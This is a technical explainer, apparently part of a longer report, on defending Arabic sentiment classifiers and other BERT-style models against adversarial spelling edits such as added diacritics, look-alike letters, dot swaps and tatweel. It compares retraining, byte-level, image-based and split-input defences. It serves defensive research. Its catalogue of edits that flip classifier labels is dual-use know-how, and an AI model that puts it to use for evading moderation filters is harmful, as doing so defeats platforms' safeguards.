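Alajmi and colleagues retrained their five sentiment classifiers against all six attacks. The table shows accuracy under attack, in per cent, before and after retraining. The last column gives the share of the lost accuracy that retraining recovered, with the range across the five models.

| Attack | AraBERT | CAMeLBERT | mBERT | XLM-T | MARBERT | Share of loss recovered |
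|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diacritics | 2 → 23 | 15 → 30 | 45 → 56 | 65 → 73 | 94 → 96 | 19–33% |
| Visual | 0 → 21 | 17 → 34 | 48 → 57 | 73 → 79 | 86 → 90 | 22–29% |
| Phonetic | 91 → 93 | 64 → 78 | 65 → 80 | 80 → 88 | 97 → 99 | 46–89% |
| Masked word | 81 → 87 | 71 → 86 | 48 → 71 | 50 → 78 | 60 → 84 | 47–65% |
| Conjunctions | 36 → 49 | 74 → 81 | 83 → 86 | 55 → 76 | 98 → 99 | 23–93% |
| Paraphrase | 14 → 52 | 22 → 67 | 28 → 61 | 11 → 48 | 14 → 62 | 45–62% |

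AraBERT's figure for diacritics is 22.61% in the study's text and 22.01% in its table. The study concludes that AraBERT made the greatest relative gains. Under the diacritics and visual attacks, however, it gained more points because it had lost more, and it recovered about the same share of its loss as the other models.

Retraining improved results on paraphrases most, by 33 to 48 points. AraBERT and XLM-T had been systematically wrong about the paraphrases, and even after retraining they scored near 50%, no better than guessing.

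Retraining also lowered accuracy on ordinary tweets by about one to two points and made training take 25 to 40% longer. Like normalization, it raises overall accuracy only if enough posts are altered. If accuracy on ordinary tweets fell by 1.5 points, AraBERT would benefit once about 7% of posts had added diacritics. MARBERT would benefit only at about 48%, because retraining raised its accuracy under that attack by less than two points.

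### Why diacritics and letter swaps resist retraining

Deleting the added diacritics would return AraBERT to 94% without retraining. Deletion reduces all marked spellings of a word to the same form, whereas a model has to learn from examples that they are equivalent. If each letter of كتاب can carry one of eight diacritics or none, the word has 9⁴ − 1 = 6,560 marked spellings. The training set contained about 14,700 tweets, so many marked spellings in the test would not have appeared in the retrained models' training data.

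Paraphrases and synonyms mostly consist of words whose meanings the model learned in pre-training, so retraining only has to correct how the model uses them. But a respelled word breaks into unfamiliar fragments, and the model can learn little about what those fragments mean from a few thousand tweets.

Retraining can't help when the tokenizer replaces whole words with unknown tokens. If the tokenizer has no entries for diacritics, كِتَابٌ جَمِيلٌ ("a beautiful book") and كِتَابٌ قَبِيحٌ ("an ugly book") both become the same two unknown tokens. The network then receives identical inputs with opposite labels, so it can't learn to tell them apart.

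None of this fully explains why AraBERT stayed at 21% to 23%, well below the level of guessing. Alajmi and colleagues may have attacked the retrained models afresh, searching until the labels flipped, or may have used too few altered tweets in training. They don't report the proportion of altered tweets or any test on an attack left out of training. This one attempt at retraining worked poorly against these edits, but a better-designed attempt might recover more.

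### Characters and bytes instead of word pieces

A character-level model reads each character as a separate unit, and a byte-level model reads each byte. The word كتاب has four characters, or eight bytes. A diacritic adds one character, or two bytes, and leaves the others in order, so it no longer changes how the rest of the word is split.

Arabic letters that look alike do not always have similar bytes. The letter ت is stored as D8 AA and ب as D8 A8, so replacing one with the other changes a single byte. But ن, which has the same basic shape as ب in the middle of a word, is D9 86 and shares neither byte with it, while ا, which looks nothing like ب, is D8 A7 and shares the first byte. *Fanar* (2025), a paper on the Arabic-centred language model of that name, notes that byte patterns often fail to preserve the similarity between characters. A network that reads bytes therefore has to learn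 from data which letters a writer might exchange.

Text can still contain characters that are missing from a character-level model's vocabulary. Salesky, Etter and Post (2021) replaced Cyrillic letters in Russian text with Latin look-alikes in *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*. With about half of the words affected, a character-level translation model scored only 0.2 BLEU. Persian ک or dotless ٮ could cause the same problem for a character-level Arabic model. A byte-level model has no unknown characters, because its vocabulary contains every possible byte.

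Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with different tokenizers, including ByT5's byte-level tokenizer, which allows a direct comparison. The figures below are for Persian questions because the test didn't include Arabic. The losses are percentages of each model's original accuracy.

| | ByT5 | mBERT | TokenMonster | Llama 3.2 | Average of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary text | 78% | 80% | 70% | 75% | 78% |
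| Loss with diacritics added | 42% | 31% | 21% | 60% | 41% |
| Loss with an Arabic keyboard | 39% | 50% | 25% | 53% | 43% |
| Loss with zero-width characters | 32% | 9% | 18% | 30% | 24% |
| Pieces per word | 7.7 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 1.9 | – |

ByT5 matched the average on both ordinary text and text with added diacritics. Because it reads bytes, it still received the letters, but it didn't learn to ignore the marks between them. It did better than average on altered English text, losing 11% on repeated letters against an average of 21%, and 6% on spelling errors against 14%.

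A model can lose a smaller share of its accuracy than another and still be no more accurate under attack. TokenMonster, whose vocabulary comes from English text, lost the smallest share of its accuracy to diacritics but started from the lowest accuracy of these models. The percentages imply that it and mBERT both answered about 55% of the diacritized questions correctly, compared with 45% for ByT5 and 30% for Llama 3.2. The test had only 40 questions, so the ten-point gap between ByT5 and the two leading models is four answers. TokenMonster splits Persian as finely as ByT5 does, so short pieces alone can't explain why it lost less.

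Reading text as bytes makes the input much longer. At the rates in the table, 512 pieces hold about 335 Persian words with mBERT's tokenizer but only 66 with ByT5's. This hardly matters for a short post, but a long review would lose its ending.

These models may benefit more from altered training copies than subword models do, because an altered copy keeps most of the original's units. One form of augmentation deletes vowel marks at random, so the model sees a word with all, some or none of its diacritics. Deleting the letters for long vowels is riskier, since كتاب ("book") without its ا becomes كتب ("books"). Extra copies can also raise accuracy on ordinary text by providing more training examples, so to measure robustness, a tester has to compare accuracy on altered text before and after augmentation.

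### Reading text as an image

Salesky and colleagues also built a translation model that takes images of text as input instead of characters. Their program draws each sentence in greyscale and cuts the image into overlapping vertical slices. A small image-processing network turns each slice into a vector, which replaces the subword embedding.

The image-based model was trained on about 200,000 sentences from TED talks. It scored 31.6 BLEU when translating ordinary Arabic into English, while a subword model scored 32.1. Adding diacritics lowered the image-based model's score by at most 4 BLEU and the subword model's by up to 31. In one diacritized sentence, a Canadian speaker mentions being the youngest of seven children. The image-based model translated it as "I'm a Canadian, and I'm the youngest of my seven sisters", and the subword model as "We grew up as a teacher, and we gave me a hug".

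The diacritics changed only about 1% to 5% of the pixels, and some other edits change none. If the font draws two spellings identically, as it should when an edit substitutes presentation forms or adds a joiner between letters that already join, the model receives the same image and must give the same output. Normalization provides the same guarantee but requires a list of characters to replace.

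Dot swaps are a harder case for a model that reads text as image slices. A dot occupies few pixels, but the model has to detect it to distinguish كتاب from كباب. Tatweel shifts the rest of the sentence sideways, so the slices fall in different places. The study tested neither edit and reports results only for translation, though it suggests spam detection as a possible use. The model took about twice as long to train as the subword model, and a classifier of this kind couldn't start from AraBERT or MARBERT.

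### Diacritics as a separate input

A developer who needs the vowels can train the tokenizer on text that contains diacritics. Kashirskiy and colleagues found that this splits everyday text into only a few more pieces, but it doesn't guarantee good results on fully diacritized text. Of the nine models that Inoue and colleagues tested, ALLaM had by far the most vocabulary entries with diacritics, yet full diacritization reduced its performance more than that of Qwen3, which had less than a tenth as many such entries.

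Giving the model letters and diacritics separately keeps the diacritics from breaking up word pieces. *Take the Hint* (2023) did this in a model that restores missing diacritics, with one input for the letters and another for whatever diacritics the writer supplied. The model was trained on partly diacritized texts, so it learned to use the marks as hints without depending on them. In *Neural Arabic Text Diacritization*, translation also improved when the marks had their own sequence.

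A classifier could use the same design. The first input would then be the same for every marked spelling of كاتب, while the second could still distinguish "writer" from "he corresponded". Wrong marks could mislead such a classifier, so its training data should include examples of them. Neither study tested classification or deliberate attacks.

### Random splits during training

Developers can also make a subword model less dependent on whole words. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), a common subword method, starts from single characters and merges frequent pairs in a fixed order. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) randomly skips some of these merges during training. The word كتاب might then appear in training as one piece, as كت and اب, or as four letters, always with the same label.

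Randomly splitting words during training prepares the network for the fragments that altered spellings produce. If it has often seen the word for "book" split into كت and اب, it has a better chance of recognizing those pieces when an inserted character separates them. *BPE-Dropout* found that models trained this way were more robust to misspelled input and represented rare pieces better. It reports no results for altered Arabic, and Altıntaş and colleagues list the method only as worth investigating. BERT's tokenizer doesn't use merges, but randomly rejecting its longest match could have a similar effect. Random splitting can't help with words that become unknown tokens.

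### Choosing a defence for each edit

The choice depends mainly on whether a rule can undo the edit without damaging ordinary text.

| Edit | What to try first | If that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Added diacritics | Delete them | A separate input, if the task needs vowels |
| Tatweel, presentation forms, invisible joiners | Normalize | No model change needed |
| Persian look-alikes | Normalize | Retrain for ambiguous cases such as final ی |
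| Doubled letters | Retrain | Random splits or a byte-level model |
| Hamza, ya and ta marbuta variants | Merge them, if accuracy on ordinary posts holds | Retrain on mixed spellings |
| Swapped dots | Retrain | A model trained on dotless text |
| Removed dots | Extend the vocabulary or restore the dots | A model trained on dotless text |
| Sound-based misspellings | Retrain | Convert dialect spelling |
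| Deleted or exchanged letters | Retrain with random splits | A byte-level model |

Which defense to try first against swapped dots depends on the threat. A platform that faces persistent attackers may prefer a model trained on dotless text, because it gives exact protection. One that sees only occasional misspellings should probably retrain instead, which keeps words such as كتاب and كباب distinct.

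Before retraining, the developer should run a sample of altered words through the tokenizer. If many become unknown tokens, the vocabulary or the model has to change first.
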